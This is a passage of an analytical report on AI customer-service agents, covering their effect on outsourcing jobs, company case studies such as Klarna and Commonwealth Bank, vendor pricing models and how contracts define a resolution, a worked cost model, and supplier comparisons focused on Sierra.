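| Lost or smaller contracts | A lost visa-processing contract took 2.2 points off growth in specialised services | Large technology clients cut support contracts, with no amount given |
| Automation | With competition, cut group growth by about 3.4 points through content moderation | No separate amount given |

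Neither company quantifies the customer contacts it has lost to AI agents. The only large effect either attributes to automation is in content moderation. An outsourcer has good reason to blame budgets and offshoring rather than AI, because those causes sound less permanent. TP's account of customer care is somewhat more believable because it acknowledges automation's effect on content moderation, but both companies sell AI products and want investors to see AI as a source of growth.

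### Jobs in the Philippines, India and the United States

With offshoring, the countries receiving the work can also gain jobs while outsourcers lose revenue. The Philippines is the world's largest centre for outsourced phone work. Its industry body, the IT and Business Process Association of the Philippines (IBPAP), counted about 1.9 million workers and $40 billion of export revenue at the end of 2025. It forecasts 1.96 million workers and $42.3 billion by the end of 2026, increases of 3% and nearly 6%. These totals cover the whole industry, including call centres, IT and back-office work.

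IBPAP's 2022 plan set a target of 2.5 million jobs for 2028, but the association now expects between 1.85 million and 2.14 million. The bottom of that range is below the industry's current employment. IBPAP also cut its 2028 revenue target from $59 billion to between $43.3 billion and $50.5 billion. Its president, Jack Madrid, attributed the revision to AI adoption, changes in what buyers want and more competition from other countries.

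The revised figures also imply that revenue per worker will rise from about $21,000 in 2025 to more than $23,000 in 2028, at either end of the forecast range. This is what would happen if the industry automated simple work and kept the harder, better-paid work, although ordinary price rises could account for much of the increase. IBPAP is a trade association with reason to present the industry as healthy, so its lower forecast is more persuasive than its count of recent growth.

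Job growth in India's outsourcing industry had slowed before 2026. Reuters reported in October 2025, using figures from the staffing firm TeamLease Digital, that India's business process industry employed about 1.65 million people in call centres, payroll and data handling. It had added fewer than 17,000 workers in each of the previous two years, compared with 130,000 in 2022–23. The slowdown began before most companies had AI agents that could complete a customer contact without human help, so AI agents are unlikely to explain all of it. TP reported strong results in India in the first half of 2026 because clients wanted offshore services. This is compatible with the wider slowdown, since one large outsourcer can win work from rivals or from more expensive countries while the industry as a whole adds few workers.

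In the United States, the Bureau of Labor Statistics counted about 2.8 million customer service representatives in 2024 and projected a fall of about 5% by 2034. The Bureau made this projection before the latest rise in companies' use of AI agents. It still expected about 340,000 openings a year, equal to about 12% of the jobs, because so many people leave the occupation. An employer can therefore shrink its customer service staff quickly just by not replacing people who leave.

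### How many companies have cut staff

*AI's effect on customer service headcount* (Gibson, 2026) reports a Gartner survey of 275 customer service leaders that fits this picture of slow reduction. Of these leaders, 21% said their organisations had reduced the number of human agents because of AI, by an average of 16.7% of the workforce over the previous 18 months. In the whole sample, 7% had rehired people after earlier reductions, and 11% planned to rehire within the next 18 months.

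The 16.7% is the average reduction among only the organisations that made cuts, about 58 of the 275. If the others cut nobody because of AI, the average across the whole sample is about 3.5%. An American employer could make a cut close to 16.7% in 18 months by leaving vacancies unfilled, since 12% of jobs open up each year.

Most of the employers in the survey seem to prefer indirect methods to forced reductions, which 20% used. Of those surveyed, 45% reported a hiring freeze and 39% were moving agents into other parts of the business. At the same time, 71% were moving agents into different roles within customer service, and more than half had hired specialists to support their AI.

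The 7% of organisations that have rehired did so after "previous reductions", which may include cuts made for reasons other than AI. If all of them had cut staff because of AI, then a third of the companies that made such cuts have already rehired some staff, and another half plan to. The 7% would also include an organisation that dismissed 200 people and took back five. Gartner predicts that half of the companies that cut customer service staff because of AI will rehire by 2027. The survey is consistent with that prediction but does not confirm it.

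Kathy Ross, a Gartner analyst, says companies rehire because they cut staff based on what managers expect AI to do, before it has done it. When the software can't handle the volume or difficulty of the work, the remaining staff can't make up the difference, and the company has to recruit and train people again. Pressure from executives makes this mistake more likely. In another Gartner survey, reported by Human Resources Director, 91% of 321 customer service leaders said their executives were pressing them to implement AI in 2026.

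Survey answers about headcount may also miss some of the effect on outsourcers. A company that lets an outsourcing contract lapse can end the work of hundreds of people without reducing its own staff.

### Klarna, Commonwealth Bank and Salesforce

Klarna, a Swedish payments company, made the best-known early claim. In February 2024 it announced that its AI assistant, built with OpenAI, had handled two-thirds of its customer service chats in its first month. It said the assistant was doing the work of 700 full-time agents and would add $40 million to Klarna's profits that year. Most of Klarna's customer service agents worked for outsourcers, so it could reduce their number without announcing redundancies of its own.

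In May 2025 Sebastian Siemiatkowski, Klarna's chief executive, told Bloomberg that the company had given too much weight to cost and that quality had suffered. Klarna began recruiting people to work remotely, on flexible hours, so that customers could always reach a human. It kept its AI assistant and used the recruits for customers the assistant served badly, although many accounts wrongly say that Klarna abandoned AI. In November 2025 the company said that the assistant was doing the work of 853 agents, more than when it started.

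In July 2025, Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced that it would cut 45 customer service jobs because a new voice bot had reduced calls by about 2,000 a week. The Finance Sector Union disputed this, saying that calls were increasing and that the bank was offering overtime and asking team leaders to answer the phones. The union took the case to Australia's workplace tribunal. In August the bank reversed its decision, apologised, accepted that the jobs were not redundant and let the affected staff choose whether to stay, move to another role or leave. The bot may well have answered 2,000 calls a week, but the bank wrongly assumed that total demand would stay the same, so that every call the bot took would be one fewer for its staff.

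In the summer of 2025, Salesforce's chief executive, Marc Benioff, played down the idea that AI would cause mass layoffs and described it as a way to help workers do more. By early September he had said in a podcast interview that Salesforce had reduced its customer support staff from 9,000 to about 5,000 because AI agents were handling so much of the work. The company said it had moved hundreds of those people into sales and other departments and no longer needed to fill support vacancies as they arose.

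A reduction of 4,000 is about 44%, far above Gartner's 16.7% average. Salesforce sells the AI agents that it credits for the change, so the announcement was also an advertisement. The announcement did not include a breakdown of how many of the 4,000 the company dismissed, how many it moved and how many left without being replaced.

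## Deciding which contacts to hand over and what they will cost

Some companies have cut customer service staff before finding out what their AI agent could handle. It is safer to choose one type of contact at a time and work out what each will cost under the vendor's contract before cutting staff. An agent saves money only on contacts it can finish, so the choice of contacts determines much of the cost.

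### Six tests for a type of contact

When Alibaba tested its AI agent on Taobao in August 2024, it gave the agent only standardised problems with written procedures, which made up 5.8% of the chats in the experiment. Wang and colleagues found that the agent finished only 35% of those chats without a human worker taking over. Agents have improved since then, but a company should still expect human workers to take over many of the contacts it assigns to an agent.

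Volume matters because a company pays to connect, test and maintain the agent for each type of contact, however many customers ask about it. If maintenance for one type costs $40,000 a year and the agent saves $1 on each contact, the company needs 40,000 of those contacts a year to break even. In *Will AI Cost More Than Offshore Human Agents in Customer Service?*, Clark quotes Matt Nalley of the outsourcer Magellan Solutions USA, who expects AI to be cheaper than a person for almost all simple, repeatable requests. His view is more believable because an outsourcer has little reason to concede this.

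The type of contact also needs a written procedure. If two experienced workers would settle the same case differently, the company has no definite procedure to give the agent. The agent must have access to the data it needs, which a manager can check by watching a worker handle a few cases. If the worker has to ring the warehouse or ask a colleague, the agent will get stuck at the same point.

The next two tests are whether the company can undo each action the agent might take, and how much harm a wrong one would do. If the agent gets 1% of cases wrong, its mistakes cost at most 60 cents a contact on $60 refunds, but up to $20 a contact on $2,000 payments, which is far more than the agent could save. Some of the harm also falls on customers and doesn't appear in the company's accounts.

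Finally, the company should consider how upset the customer is likely to be. On Taobao, human workers could usually rescue a chat that was too difficult for the agent. Those chats took longer than chats that people handled throughout, but customers rated them about the same. When the agent had already frustrated the customer, workers who took over did much worse, and ratings were nearly a point lower on a five-point scale. If the company can predict distress from the type of contact, it should send those customers straight to staff.

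A strong result on one test cannot make up for a bad one on another. Low volume only makes automation unprofitable, but if an action is irreversible and has serious consequences, that is a reason to keep it with staff, however many customers ask for it.

Patrick Quinlan, an analyst at Gartner, would hand over less than these tests allow. Fisher (2026), in *AI's Broken Promise*, reports his view that generative AI resolves problems unreliably because it doesn't always respond the same way to the same input. He would use it to talk to the customer and collect the details, and leave the resolution to a person or to software with fixed rules. This is a good argument against letting a language model decide refunds unchecked, but a weaker one against an agent like Nubank's, where code enforces the most important steps.

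### A delivery query, a disputed payment and a bereavement

The table applies the six tests to three types of contact. The entries are judgements about a typical large company, and a particular company's records could change them.

| Test | Delivery query | Disputed card payment | Bereavement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volume | High | Moderate | Low |
| Written procedure | Short and clear | Clear, with many branches | Exists, but families' circumstances vary |
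| Data the agent can reach | Order and carrier records | Card records, but not the merchant's side of the story | Little until the family sends documents |
| Can the company undo the action? | Mostly, and small refunds limit the loss | It can replace a blocked card, but may not recover a refund | Often not, once it has closed an account or paid out money |
| Harm of a mistake | The price of the goods | Lost money or continuing fraud | Money to the wrong person, and added grief |
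| Is the customer upset? | Sometimes | Often | Almost always |

Delivery queries pass every test, so they are the natural place to start. The company can still limit what the agent does. If the kettle shop gives the agent the same $50 refund limit as its front-line staff, the agent can trace parcels and approve most claims, but a claim for the $60 kettle goes to the refunds team.

A disputed card payment is best split between an AI agent and a human worker. Some AI vendors already sell agents for the whole task, and Sacra, an investment research firm, lists disputing transactions and replacing credit cards among the things Decagon's agents can do. But the tests support handing over only the steps before the refund decision. The agent can show the customer the details of the payment, which may be enough for her to recognise it. It can also block the card, order a new one and record her account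 of what happened. A human worker then decides whether the bank should refund her, because that decision involves more money and often conflicting evidence.

Bereavement contacts should go to staff. A widow who wants to close her late husband's account will probably fail the agent's identity check, since the account isn't hers, and an agent that follows the sample retail policy described earlier would turn her away. The agent's only task should be to recognise the situation and transfer her at once. The company gives up very little, because few of its contacts are about a death.

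### Four ways of charging

Vendors charge per seat, per conversation, per action or per outcome. The same agent doing the same work can cost very different amounts under each.

A seat is a licence for one human user, so this pricing suits agent-assist tools and software for employees. Salesforce's *Agentforce Pricing* lists $125 per user per month for unlimited use by service staff. Zendesk lists Copilot, its agent-assist tool, at $600 a year on the online marketplace of AWS, Amazon's cloud business. Per-seat pricing fits an AI agent badly. Sierra's *Outcome-based pricing for AI agents* points out that a company that sells seats loses revenue if its AI works so well that clients need fewer workers. Sierra, an AI vendor that doesn't depend on seats, benefits from this argument, but a buyer can still ask a seat-based supplier how much the bill for seats will fall.

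Under per-conversation pricing, the company pays for each conversation whether or not the agent solves the problem. At Salesforce's price of $2 per conversation, an agent that resolves half its conversations costs $4 per resolution. Decagon offers a fixed rate per conversation or a higher rate per resolution. Jiang (2024) writes in *Pricing the AI Agent Economy* that most Decagon customers choose to pay per conversation because the bills are predictable and nobody has to argue over whether a frustrated customer who stopped replying counts as "resolved". Jiang is Decagon's director of product, and per-conversation pricing also spares Decagon the cost of failed attempts.

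Per-action pricing charges for each step the agent takes. Salesforce's *Flex Credits Rate Card* (2026) sets 20 credits for a standard action and 30 for one on a voice call, or 10 and 15 cents at $500 per 100,000 credits. In one of Salesforce's examples, a customer asks where an order is, and the agent verifies the customer and retrieves the order. Those two actions cost 20 cents, and data services can cost extra. Buyers should also check the arithmetic in the examples. Salesforce lists a phone call that changes a booking at 15 cents, but the call takes four voice actions and so costs 60 cents, which matches the monthly total on the same page.

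Under per-outcome, or outcome-based, pricing, the vendor charges for each agreed result. Salesforce charges $2 per resolution for its Help Agent, a ready-made service agent launched in July 2026. Fin, Intercom's AI agent, costs $0.99 per outcome, with a base plan of $49 a month that includes the first 50 resolutions. Zendesk's marketplace listing shows a price of $1.50 per automated resolution, but Zendesk is moving customers to a new system and tells them to ask its sales staff for the new prices.

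| Way of charging | Published price | What the company pays for |
|---|---|---|
| Per seat | $125 a month (Salesforce) | Each employee who uses the software |
| Per conversation | $2 (Salesforce) | Every conversation, including failures |
| Per action | $0.10, or $0.15 by voice (Salesforce) | Every step, including steps in failed conversations |
| Per outcome | $0.99 (Fin), $1.50 (Zendesk), $2 (Salesforce) | Each result that meets the vendor's definition |

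Paying per outcome is expensive for simple work. The $2 Salesforce charges per resolution would buy 20 standard actions. For a delivery query that takes two actions, paying per resolution is cheaper only if the agent resolves fewer than one query in ten. Mitchell (2026) points out in *Outcome-Based Pricing Models* that a flat fee costs the same for a password reset as for a complicated problem, so companies with mostly simple contacts can overpay. However, Salesforce's per-resolution price includes data services that it would otherwise charge for separately. It also cannot cost more than paying Salesforce per conversation for the same contacts, since the list price of both is $2.

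Sierra argues in *Outcomemaxxing* (2026) that outcome pricing works only if the software does the job with little human help and both sides can tell that the software caused the result. A delivery query meets both conditions. If an AI agent opens a payment dispute and a person decides it, the two sides could disagree about who resolved it. That difficulty may help explain why few companies have signed outcome-based contracts. HFS Research's *CX buyers want outcome-based pricing, yet their contracts still pay for effort* reports that 76% of the enterprise clients it surveyed and interviewed are open to pricing based on outcomes or shared gains, but only 5% have a contract of that kind.

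List prices are only a guide for a large buyer. Sierra, which investors value at $30 billion, counts JPMorganChase among its customers (Sierra's *Series F (Building the digital front door)* (2026)). It publishes no prices and agrees the criteria for each outcome with the client. *Salesforce’s new prepackaged service agent gets progressive disclosure right* reports that Salesforce has also offered flat fees per login or per member, with unlimited resolutions. Fixed charges add to all of these. Fin's *Decagon AI Pricing in 2026* puts Decagon's platform fee at about $50,000 a year and Ada's annual minimum at $30,000 or more, but Fin competes with both companies. Mansfield, who advises companies on software contracts, notes that Salesforce sells resolutions in prepaid packs of at least 1,000 and recommends treating both the price and the minimum as negotiable.

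### What counts as "resolved" in the contract

Most customers don't say whether an answer helped. They close the window, and the contract has to assign a meaning to their silence.

| Product | How long the customer must be silent | Does the company pay? |
|---|---|---|
| Fin, chat and email | 24 hours after an answer | Yes |
| Fin Voice | No wait; the call ends after one answer | Yes |
| Salesforce Help Agent, chat | 2 hours | Yes, after at least two turns of messages |
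| Salesforce Help Agent, phone | 10 minutes | Yes, after at least two turns |
| Zendesk AI agents | 72 hours | Only if a language model judges that the agent solved the problem |

If the kettle customer gives up after the agent points her to her account settings, Fin charges the shop $0.99 the next day. Salesforce's Help Agent would charge $2 after two hours, provided she had exchanged at least two turns of messages with it. Zendesk might charge nothing, because its language model could detect that the agent never dealt with the refund. That check is better than treating silence alone as a resolution, but the model reads only the text of the conversation, so it would probably count a chat as resolved if the agent promised a refund that never arrived.

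Salesforce launched the Help Agent with a promise not to charge if a customer "walks away unhappy", but a conversation can still count as resolved if an unhappy customer leaves without comment. Martin's *Complete Guide to Agentforce Pricing Options*, which reports answers from Salesforce executive Prasad Raje, gives the formal test. A conversation counts as resolved if it has at least two turns, the customer's final feedback is not explicitly negative, and either the customer did not escalate or the final feedback is explicitly positive. Raje said Salesforce cannot see why a customer closes a tab or what the customer does next. Mitchell's table of vendors can also mislead buyers, because it says Salesforce requires an explicit "yes" from the customer, although silence is enough.

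Some of Fin's charges are less obvious. Intercom bills for a "procedure handoff", in which Fin follows the company's instructions until they tell it to pass the customer to staff, according to Sher's *Fin AI Agent outcomes*. In the disputed-payment case, a bank that uses Fin to collect the details would pay $0.99 for each handoff and then pay a worker to decide the claim. A company also pays if a customer asks for a person, Fin asks for more information first because the company has turned on that setting, and the customer then stops replying. It also pays if a member of staff closes a conversation after Fin has answered and before any escalation.

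Intercom also has billing rules that favour the buyer. It charges once per conversation, however many questions Fin answers. It charges nothing if Fin merely greets the customer, if the customer ignores a clarifying question, or if Fin escalates because it detects frustration. Fin Voice has a looser test for a resolution than chat does. Intercom says a call counts as resolved if the caller gets one answer and is then cut off "for any reason", so Intercom can charge for a dropped call.

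Many companies use a longer period than any of these themselves. Mitchell notes that many contact centres consider a case resolved only if the customer doesn't call back within 30 days, ten times Zendesk's 72 hours. A contract can reduce this difference by tying payment to whether customers return. *Gartner's AI Cost Prediction Is Wrong* (Miller, 2026) describes a contract between Miller's employer, the contact-centre technology firm Sabio, and a large telecommunications company. Sabio earns a fee for each completed interaction and an additional payment only if the customer doesn't return with the same problem.

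### What a million contacts cost

In this illustrative example, a company sends a million contacts to an AI agent. The vendor bills half of them as resolved, at $1 each, and the agent transfers the other half to staff. A contact that staff handle from the start costs $5. Beyond the usual rate of repeat contacts, 20% of the billed resolutions come back to staff, and each costs another $5. Transferred contacts take staff 19% more time than they would have without the agent. The platform and the people who maintain the agent cost a fixed $500,000.

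| Item | Calculation | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor's fees | 500,000 × $1 | $500,000 |
| Fixed fees | | $500,000 |
| Staff time on transferred contacts | 500,000 × $5 × 1.19 | $2,975,000 |
| Staff time on extra returns | 100,000 × $5 | $500,000 |
| Total with the agent | | $4,475,000 |
| Total with staff only | 1,000,000 × $5 | $5,000,000 |

The company saves $525,000, or 10.5%. The agent resolves 500,000 contacts at $1 each instead of $5, which on its own would save $2 million, but longer transfers add $475,000 in costs, and extra returns and fixed fees add $500,000 each.

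The general formula for the cost with an agent is:

Cost = F + N × [r × p + (1 − r) × h × (1 + t) + r × b × h]

Here N is the number of contacts, r is the share that the vendor bills as resolved, p is the vendor's fee for each billed resolution, and h is the cost of a human contact. In addition, t is the extra time on transferred contacts, b is the share of billed resolutions that come back, above the usual rate, and F is the fixed fees. The company saves money if the result is less than N × h.

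Changing one assumption at a time shows which ones matter:

| Change to the example | Cost with the agent | Cost with staff only | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $4.475m | $5m | $525,000 (10.5%) |
| No extra returns | $3.975m | $5m | $1.025m (20.5%) |
| The vendor bills 68% as resolved | $3.764m | $5m | $1.236m (24.7%) |
| The vendor bills 35% as resolved | $5.068m | $5m | −$67,500 (−1.4%) |
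| The vendor charges $2 per resolution | $4.975m | $5m | $25,000 (0.5%) |
| Staff cost $15 a contact | $11.425m | $15m | $3.575m (23.8%) |
| Offshore staff cost $2 a contact | $2.39m | $2m | −$390,000 (−19.5%) |

The 68% in the table is the share of chats that Agentforce agents did not escalate, and the 35% is the share that Alibaba's agent finished alone in 2024. Under the example's other assumptions, the agent breaks even when the vendor bills about 37% of contacts as resolved. The $15 comes from Asplund's *AI support agents vs help desk SaaS*, which compares it with about $1.50 for AI. Even at $15, the example saves less than 24%, rather than the 90% implied by that comparison, because staff still handle so many of the contacts.

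The financial case for the agent is weakest when it replaces offshore staff. If they cost $2 a contact, the company would lose $390,000 by using the agent. The two options cost the same when a human contact costs about $3.28.

The figure for transferred contacts comes from Taobao, where chats that were too difficult for the agent lasted 19.1% longer than comparable chats that people handled throughout. That increase is for the whole chat, including the customer's time with the agent, so the extra staff time may have been smaller. Chats in which the agent had frustrated the customer lasted 40.8% longer. A handover could also save time if the agent has already verified the customer and collected the details. If transferred contacts took staff no extra time, the saving in the example would rise to $1 million.

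The 20% for extra returns is an assumption, and it could be too high. On Taobao, the chats that the agent finished alone led to no more repeat contacts than similar chats with human workers. If that held here, the saving would be nearer 20.5%. But the Taobao chats covered carefully selected, standardised problems, and a company that gives its agent harder ones may do worse. Halving the extra returns would save $250,000, the same as halving the vendor's fee. A contract that refunded the fee for every extra return would save only $100,000, because most of the cost of a false resolution is the staff time needed to fix it.

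The example is optimistic because it assumes that every contact would cost $5 if staff handled it. AI agents tend to resolve the easy contacts, which also cost less when staff handle them. Suppose the contacts that the agent resolves would have cost $4 and those it transfers would have cost $6, which still averages $5. If returning customers also cost $4 each to handle, the company would spend $4.97 million and save only $30,000. Before signing a contract, a company should therefore measure how long its staff spend on each type of contact instead of using an overall average.

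Saving staff time saves money only if the company reduces paid hours or avoids hiring. This is easier with an outsourcer that bills per contact than with employees on fixed salaries.

### Gartner's forecast and the vendors' replies

Gartner (2026) predicted on 26 January that the cost per resolution for generative AI in customer service would exceed $3 by 2030, above the cost of many offshore workers who serve consumers. It expects this because data centres are becoming more expensive, AI vendors will stop subsidising prices to win customers, and companies are giving AI more complicated work, which needs more computing and more highly paid specialists. Fisher cites estimates that the companies behind language models subsidise their services by up to 90%.

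Gartner's forecast for 2030 is less dramatic than it looks next to a $0.99 list price. Quinlan says companies often overlook the total cost of ownership, which includes the specialists they hire as well as the vendor's fees. In the worked example, vendor and fixed fees already total $2 per billed resolution. If that rose to $3, the company with $5 staff would save only $25,000, and the company with $2 offshore staff would lose $890,000. The offshore company also loses money at today's assumed prices, so its decision doesn't depend on whether the forecast is right.

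However, Gartner's comparison may make offshore work look cheaper than it is. Clark points out that figures below $3 often cover only labour and leave out management, training, quality checks and staff turnover. These figures also tend to be for simpler work. Cost per contact understates the cost of solving a problem when some contacts fail. If an offshore contact costs $2 and three in ten problems go unsolved, each solved problem costs about $2.86.

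Computing costs are the main point of dispute. On 17 August, Gartner (2026) predicted that the cost of running AI models for each agentic workflow (a task in which an agent takes several steps) would rise more than fivefold through 2028. Each unit of computing is getting cheaper, but agents use far more of it than chatbots do. Sierra expects the cost of "raw intelligence" to fall. Intercom replaced the outside model that wrote Fin's answers with its own, Apex, which it calls "far cheaper" than any alternative. It says the change raised the resolution rate at one large gaming customer from 68% to 75%. In the worked example, the same improvement would save about $277,000 more.

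Both predictions can be true, because cheaper computing lowers the bill while using more of it raises the bill. The buyer needs to know how much of the vendor's price pays for computing, but vendors don't publish that. If it is 10 cents of a $1 fee, a fivefold rise in the cost of computing, passed on in full, would raise the fee to $1.40 and cost the company in the example $200,000 of its $525,000 saving. If it is 30 cents, the fee would rise to $2.20 and the company would lose money.

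Miller replies to Gartner that costs spiral because vendors charge for usage and so have no reason to control it. Sabio's own contracts pay by results, which gives him a reason to say so. Paying by results protects the buyer from the cost of inefficient software, but only until the contract comes up for renewal. Sierra argues that the price of software sold by usage will fall with the cost of computing, while an outcome keeps its value whatever the model costs. If Sierra is right, a vendor that prices by value can keep the savings, and the buyer may not benefit. Mitchell recommends agreeing a cap on renewal prices before signing the first contract, which protects the buyer against increases but would not pass on any savings.

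Emily Potosky, another Gartner analyst, told CX Dive that companies, which used to replace expensive workers with cheaper technology, are now considering replacing cheaper workers with expensive technology. For some contacts the technology is still cheaper. If an agent handles a million delivery queries at Salesforce's price of 20 cents for two actions and resolves 80% of them, the total cost is about $1.5 million, with the example's other assumptions unchanged. Offshore staff at $2 a contact would cost $2 million. If the agent resolved only half the queries, it would cost more than the offshore staff.

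## Choosing a vendor or building the agent in-house

A company can buy an AI agent that a vendor builds and maintains, set one up itself on a software platform, or write its own around a language model. The choice affects the cost per contact and also who learns how to serve the company's customers. If a vendor runs the agent, the vendor gains that knowledge, and the company may struggle to get it back later.

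### Five kinds of supplier

Specialist AI vendors, such as Sierra, Decagon, Parloa and PolyAI, sell AI agents and little else. They connect the agent to the client's existing order, billing and help-desk systems. Parloa, which began in Berlin, and PolyAI, from London, concentrate on phone calls. Decagon's customers include Duolingo and Notion, Parloa's include Allianz, and PolyAI's include Marriott. All four are private, so their revenue figures come from the companies or from analysts' estimates.

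Service-software companies, such as Salesforce, Zendesk and Intercom, sell the programs staff use to read and answer enquiries. Their AI agents already have access to the client's case records, which saves a lot of integration work. Salesforce is the largest of the three. Xinhua's *Salesforce reports record Q3 revenue despite falling net income* (2026) puts its revenue at $11.6 billion for the three months to October. Salesforce (2026) put the annual recurring revenue (the yearly value of running contracts) of Agentforce, its agent platform, at $1.2 billion in the quarter to April. That is under 3% of the revenue Salesforce expects this year, and it includes agents that do other work, such as sales.

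EconoTimes' *Salesforce Raises Revenue Outlook as AI Use Grows in Fiscal Q3* (2026) gives a larger figure of nearly $3.9 billion in annual recurring revenue, but that combines Agentforce with Data 360, a product for managing customer data. Salesforce also reported 7.2 billion tasks for its AI agents and features in the latest quarter, but that count covers far more than customer service.

In June Salesforce agreed to buy Fin, formerly Intercom, for about $3.6 billion. The company has renamed itself after its AI agent. Salesforce expects to complete the purchase by the end of January 2027. It says Fin has more than 30,000 customers, but that number may include companies that use only its older help-desk software. It also reports an average resolution rate of 76%, but Fin counts a conversation as resolved when the customer doesn't reply.

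Contact-centre platforms, such as Genesys, NICE and Amazon Connect, run the phone lines, queues and routing. Their AI agents can answer before a call reaches the queue, and the client doesn't have to change its phone system. NICE bought the AI vendor Cognigy in 2025 for about $955 million. In the same year Salesforce, which buyers may be considering as an alternative to Genesys, and another software company, ServiceNow, agreed to invest a total of $1.5 billion in Genesys.

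Outsourcers such as TP and Concentrix also sell AI agents, but neither company publishes its revenue from them.

AI developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google sell their models to most of the other suppliers and also directly to companies such as Klarna. A client that buys directly avoids paying a middleman, but it has to build more of the system itself, including the connections to its records and the handover to staff. Developers and vendors can also have close ties. For example, Bret Taylor, chief executive of the vendor Sierra, chairs OpenAI's board.

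| Supplier | Latest figure | Whose figure |
|---|---|---|
| Sierra | Over $400 million of ARR, October 2026 | Company |
| Agentforce | $1.2 billion of ARR, quarter to April 2026 | Company |
| Zendesk | $2 billion of ARR, whole business | Estimate in Sacra's *Decagon vs Sierra* |
| NICE | About $2.7 billion of revenue in 2024, whole business | Company accounts |
| Fin | $3.6 billion purchase price, June 2026 | Buyer (Salesforce) |
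| Decagon | $4.5 billion valuation, January 2026 | Company |
| Parloa | $3 billion valuation, January 2026 | Company |
| PolyAI | $86 million raised, December 2025 | Company |

The figures for Zendesk and NICE cover mature businesses that mostly sell things other than AI agents, while the valuations reflect the growth investors expected. A buyer therefore can't use this table to rank the suppliers' agents.

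### Sierra

Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, and Clay Bavor, a former Google executive, launched Sierra in February 2024. On 23 November 2026 they announced they were raising $1.75 billion at a valuation of $30 billion. The company's valuation in May was $15.8 billion (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sierra raises $1.75B at a $30B valuation for AI customer service agents*). CMSWire reports earlier valuations, and Sacra has estimated Sierra's revenue over the same period.

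| Funding round | Valuation | ARR at about that time | Valuation divided by ARR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2024 | $4.5 billion | $26 million | About 170 |
| September 2025 | $10 billion | $100 million | About 100 |
| May 2026 | $15.8 billion | $200 million | About 79 |
| November 2026 | $30 billion | $400 million | About 75 |

Sierra's valuation has nearly doubled since May because its revenue has doubled and investors are paying roughly the same multiple of revenue as before. For a buyer, the funding round mainly means that Sierra is unlikely to run out of money soon, and it doesn't show how well the agents work.

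The $400 million in annual recurring revenue (ARR) is Sierra's own figure, and its reliability depends on the company's contracts. Some start-ups multiply one good month's revenue by 12 and call the result ARR. An unofficial copy of a Verge column on thevergetoday.pages.dev reports that Sierra signs contracts of at least 12 months and bills a year in advance, which makes its ARR more dependable. Billing in advance also complicates Sierra's claim to charge only for outcomes, because a client has to estimate how many outcomes it will need and may bear the cost if it guesses too high.

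Sierra's revenue also gives a rough idea of how much work its agents do. Sacra's *Sierra vs Decagon* estimates the price at about $1.50 per resolution. At that price, $400 million would pay for about 267 million resolutions a year. If a full-time worker settles 10,000 contacts a year, that is the work of about 27,000 people, equal to 6% of Concentrix's workforce. The true number could be well above or below that, because large clients may pay less per resolution and Sierra also charges for outcomes such as new loans, which probably cost more.

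Sierra's staff ran the projects, wrote the code and built the integrations for early customers such as ADP, WeightWatchers and Redfin. Sierra now also has Ghostwriter, an AI system that builds, tests and launches agents from the client's goals and rules. Sierra says that Ghostwriter then reads the agents' conversations and suggests improvements, and that agents can go live in weeks. Its agents now handle more by phone than by text, and they can take card payments during a call.

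### A customer list does not measure work

Sierra says its customers include BNY, JPMorganChase, Wells Fargo, HSBC, Cigna, Pearson and hundreds of others, but it does not say how many inquiries its agents handle for them. It also says it works with 46%, or 23, of the Fortune 50, the 50 American companies with the highest revenue. A bank would count toward the 23 whether Sierra's agent answered every call or only questions about one savings account.

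The public evidence for the companies named in Sierra's announcement varies. JPMorganChase's name links to a customer page on Sierra's website, Wells Fargo's to a video, BNY's to a social media post, and HSBC's to the registration page for a Sierra conference in London. HSBC may use the agents widely, but a conference page is little evidence of that.

JPMorganChase appears cautious about AI agents that talk to customers. EMARKETER's *JPMorgan's AI ambitions hinge on a familiar banking asset* describes a "targeted approach" and reports that the bank planned to pilot a travel-booking agent in 2026. The article does not connect the pilot to Sierra. The bank could be using Sierra for a lot of other work, but an outsider couldn't tell from a list of customers.

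*Guardian hands 1 million dental calls a year to Sierra's AI agents* (Dina, 2026) reports that Guardian Life, an American insurer, plans to have Sierra take about a million calls a year that check dental benefits, as well as payments and questions about claims. Guardian has not said what share of the calls it expects the agent to resolve. At $1.50 each, a million resolved calls would bring Sierra $1.5 million a year, less than 0.4% of its annual recurring revenue. Guardian is also still using conventional outsourcing. In July it signed a seven-year deal with the IT services company HCLTech, which is taking over Guardian's centre in India and nearly 2,000 of its staff.

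Sierra has said that its agents in retail "reach over 90% of Americans". That figure probably counts all customers of the retailers that use Sierra, most of whom may never have talked to one of its agents. If a retailer with 100 million customers put an agent on its returns line and 1% of them used it, the agent would reach 100 million people by that measure but talk to one million.

A buyer who speaks to one of a vendor's clients should ask how many contacts of each type the agent received in a recent month, how many it finished without staff, and how many of those customers came back within a week. The client should also be able to say which types of contact it tried with the agent and then returned to staff. Vendors seldom volunteer that information, and it is often the most useful to a company deciding which contacts to give an agent first.

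### Who controls the agent

Buying, configuring and building an agent differ most in who controls its instructions, its conversation records, the choice of model and the timing of changes. The table shows the usual arrangement under each option, though a large client can negotiate a better one.

| | Buy from a vendor that runs the agent | Configure a platform | Build in-house |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | The client sets the rules, and the vendor's staff or tools turn them into an agent | The client writes them in the platform's format | The client writes the rules and the code |
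| Conversation records | The vendor holds them, and the contract sets the client's access | The platform holds them, often beside the client's case records | The client holds them, but a model developer usually processes the text |
| Choice of model | The vendor | The platform, sometimes with a list for the client to choose from | The client |
| Timing of changes | The vendor can change the models, and the client approves changes to the rules | The client publishes its own changes, and the platform updates on its own schedule | The client, until the developer retires a model |

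With a managed vendor, the client's rules are separate from the working agent. Sierra's *Constellation of models* says that clients define the agent's policies, tools, guardrails, knowledge and tone, and that Sierra turns these into a finished agent. This step can introduce errors. If the kettle shop's rule is that the agent may refund up to $50, the shop needs to know whether code enforces the limit or the language model has only been told to respect it, which the shop's own policy document won't show.

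Platforms narrow this gap by letting the client's own staff write the instructions the agent follows. Decagon, though a specialist vendor, does something similar with its Agent Operating Procedures, which let people who aren't engineers set the conditions for an escalation or an action in another system. A manager who knows the refund policy can then change the agent's instructions the same afternoon. She can also introduce an error just as quickly, so the company needs someone to check each change before it reaches customers.

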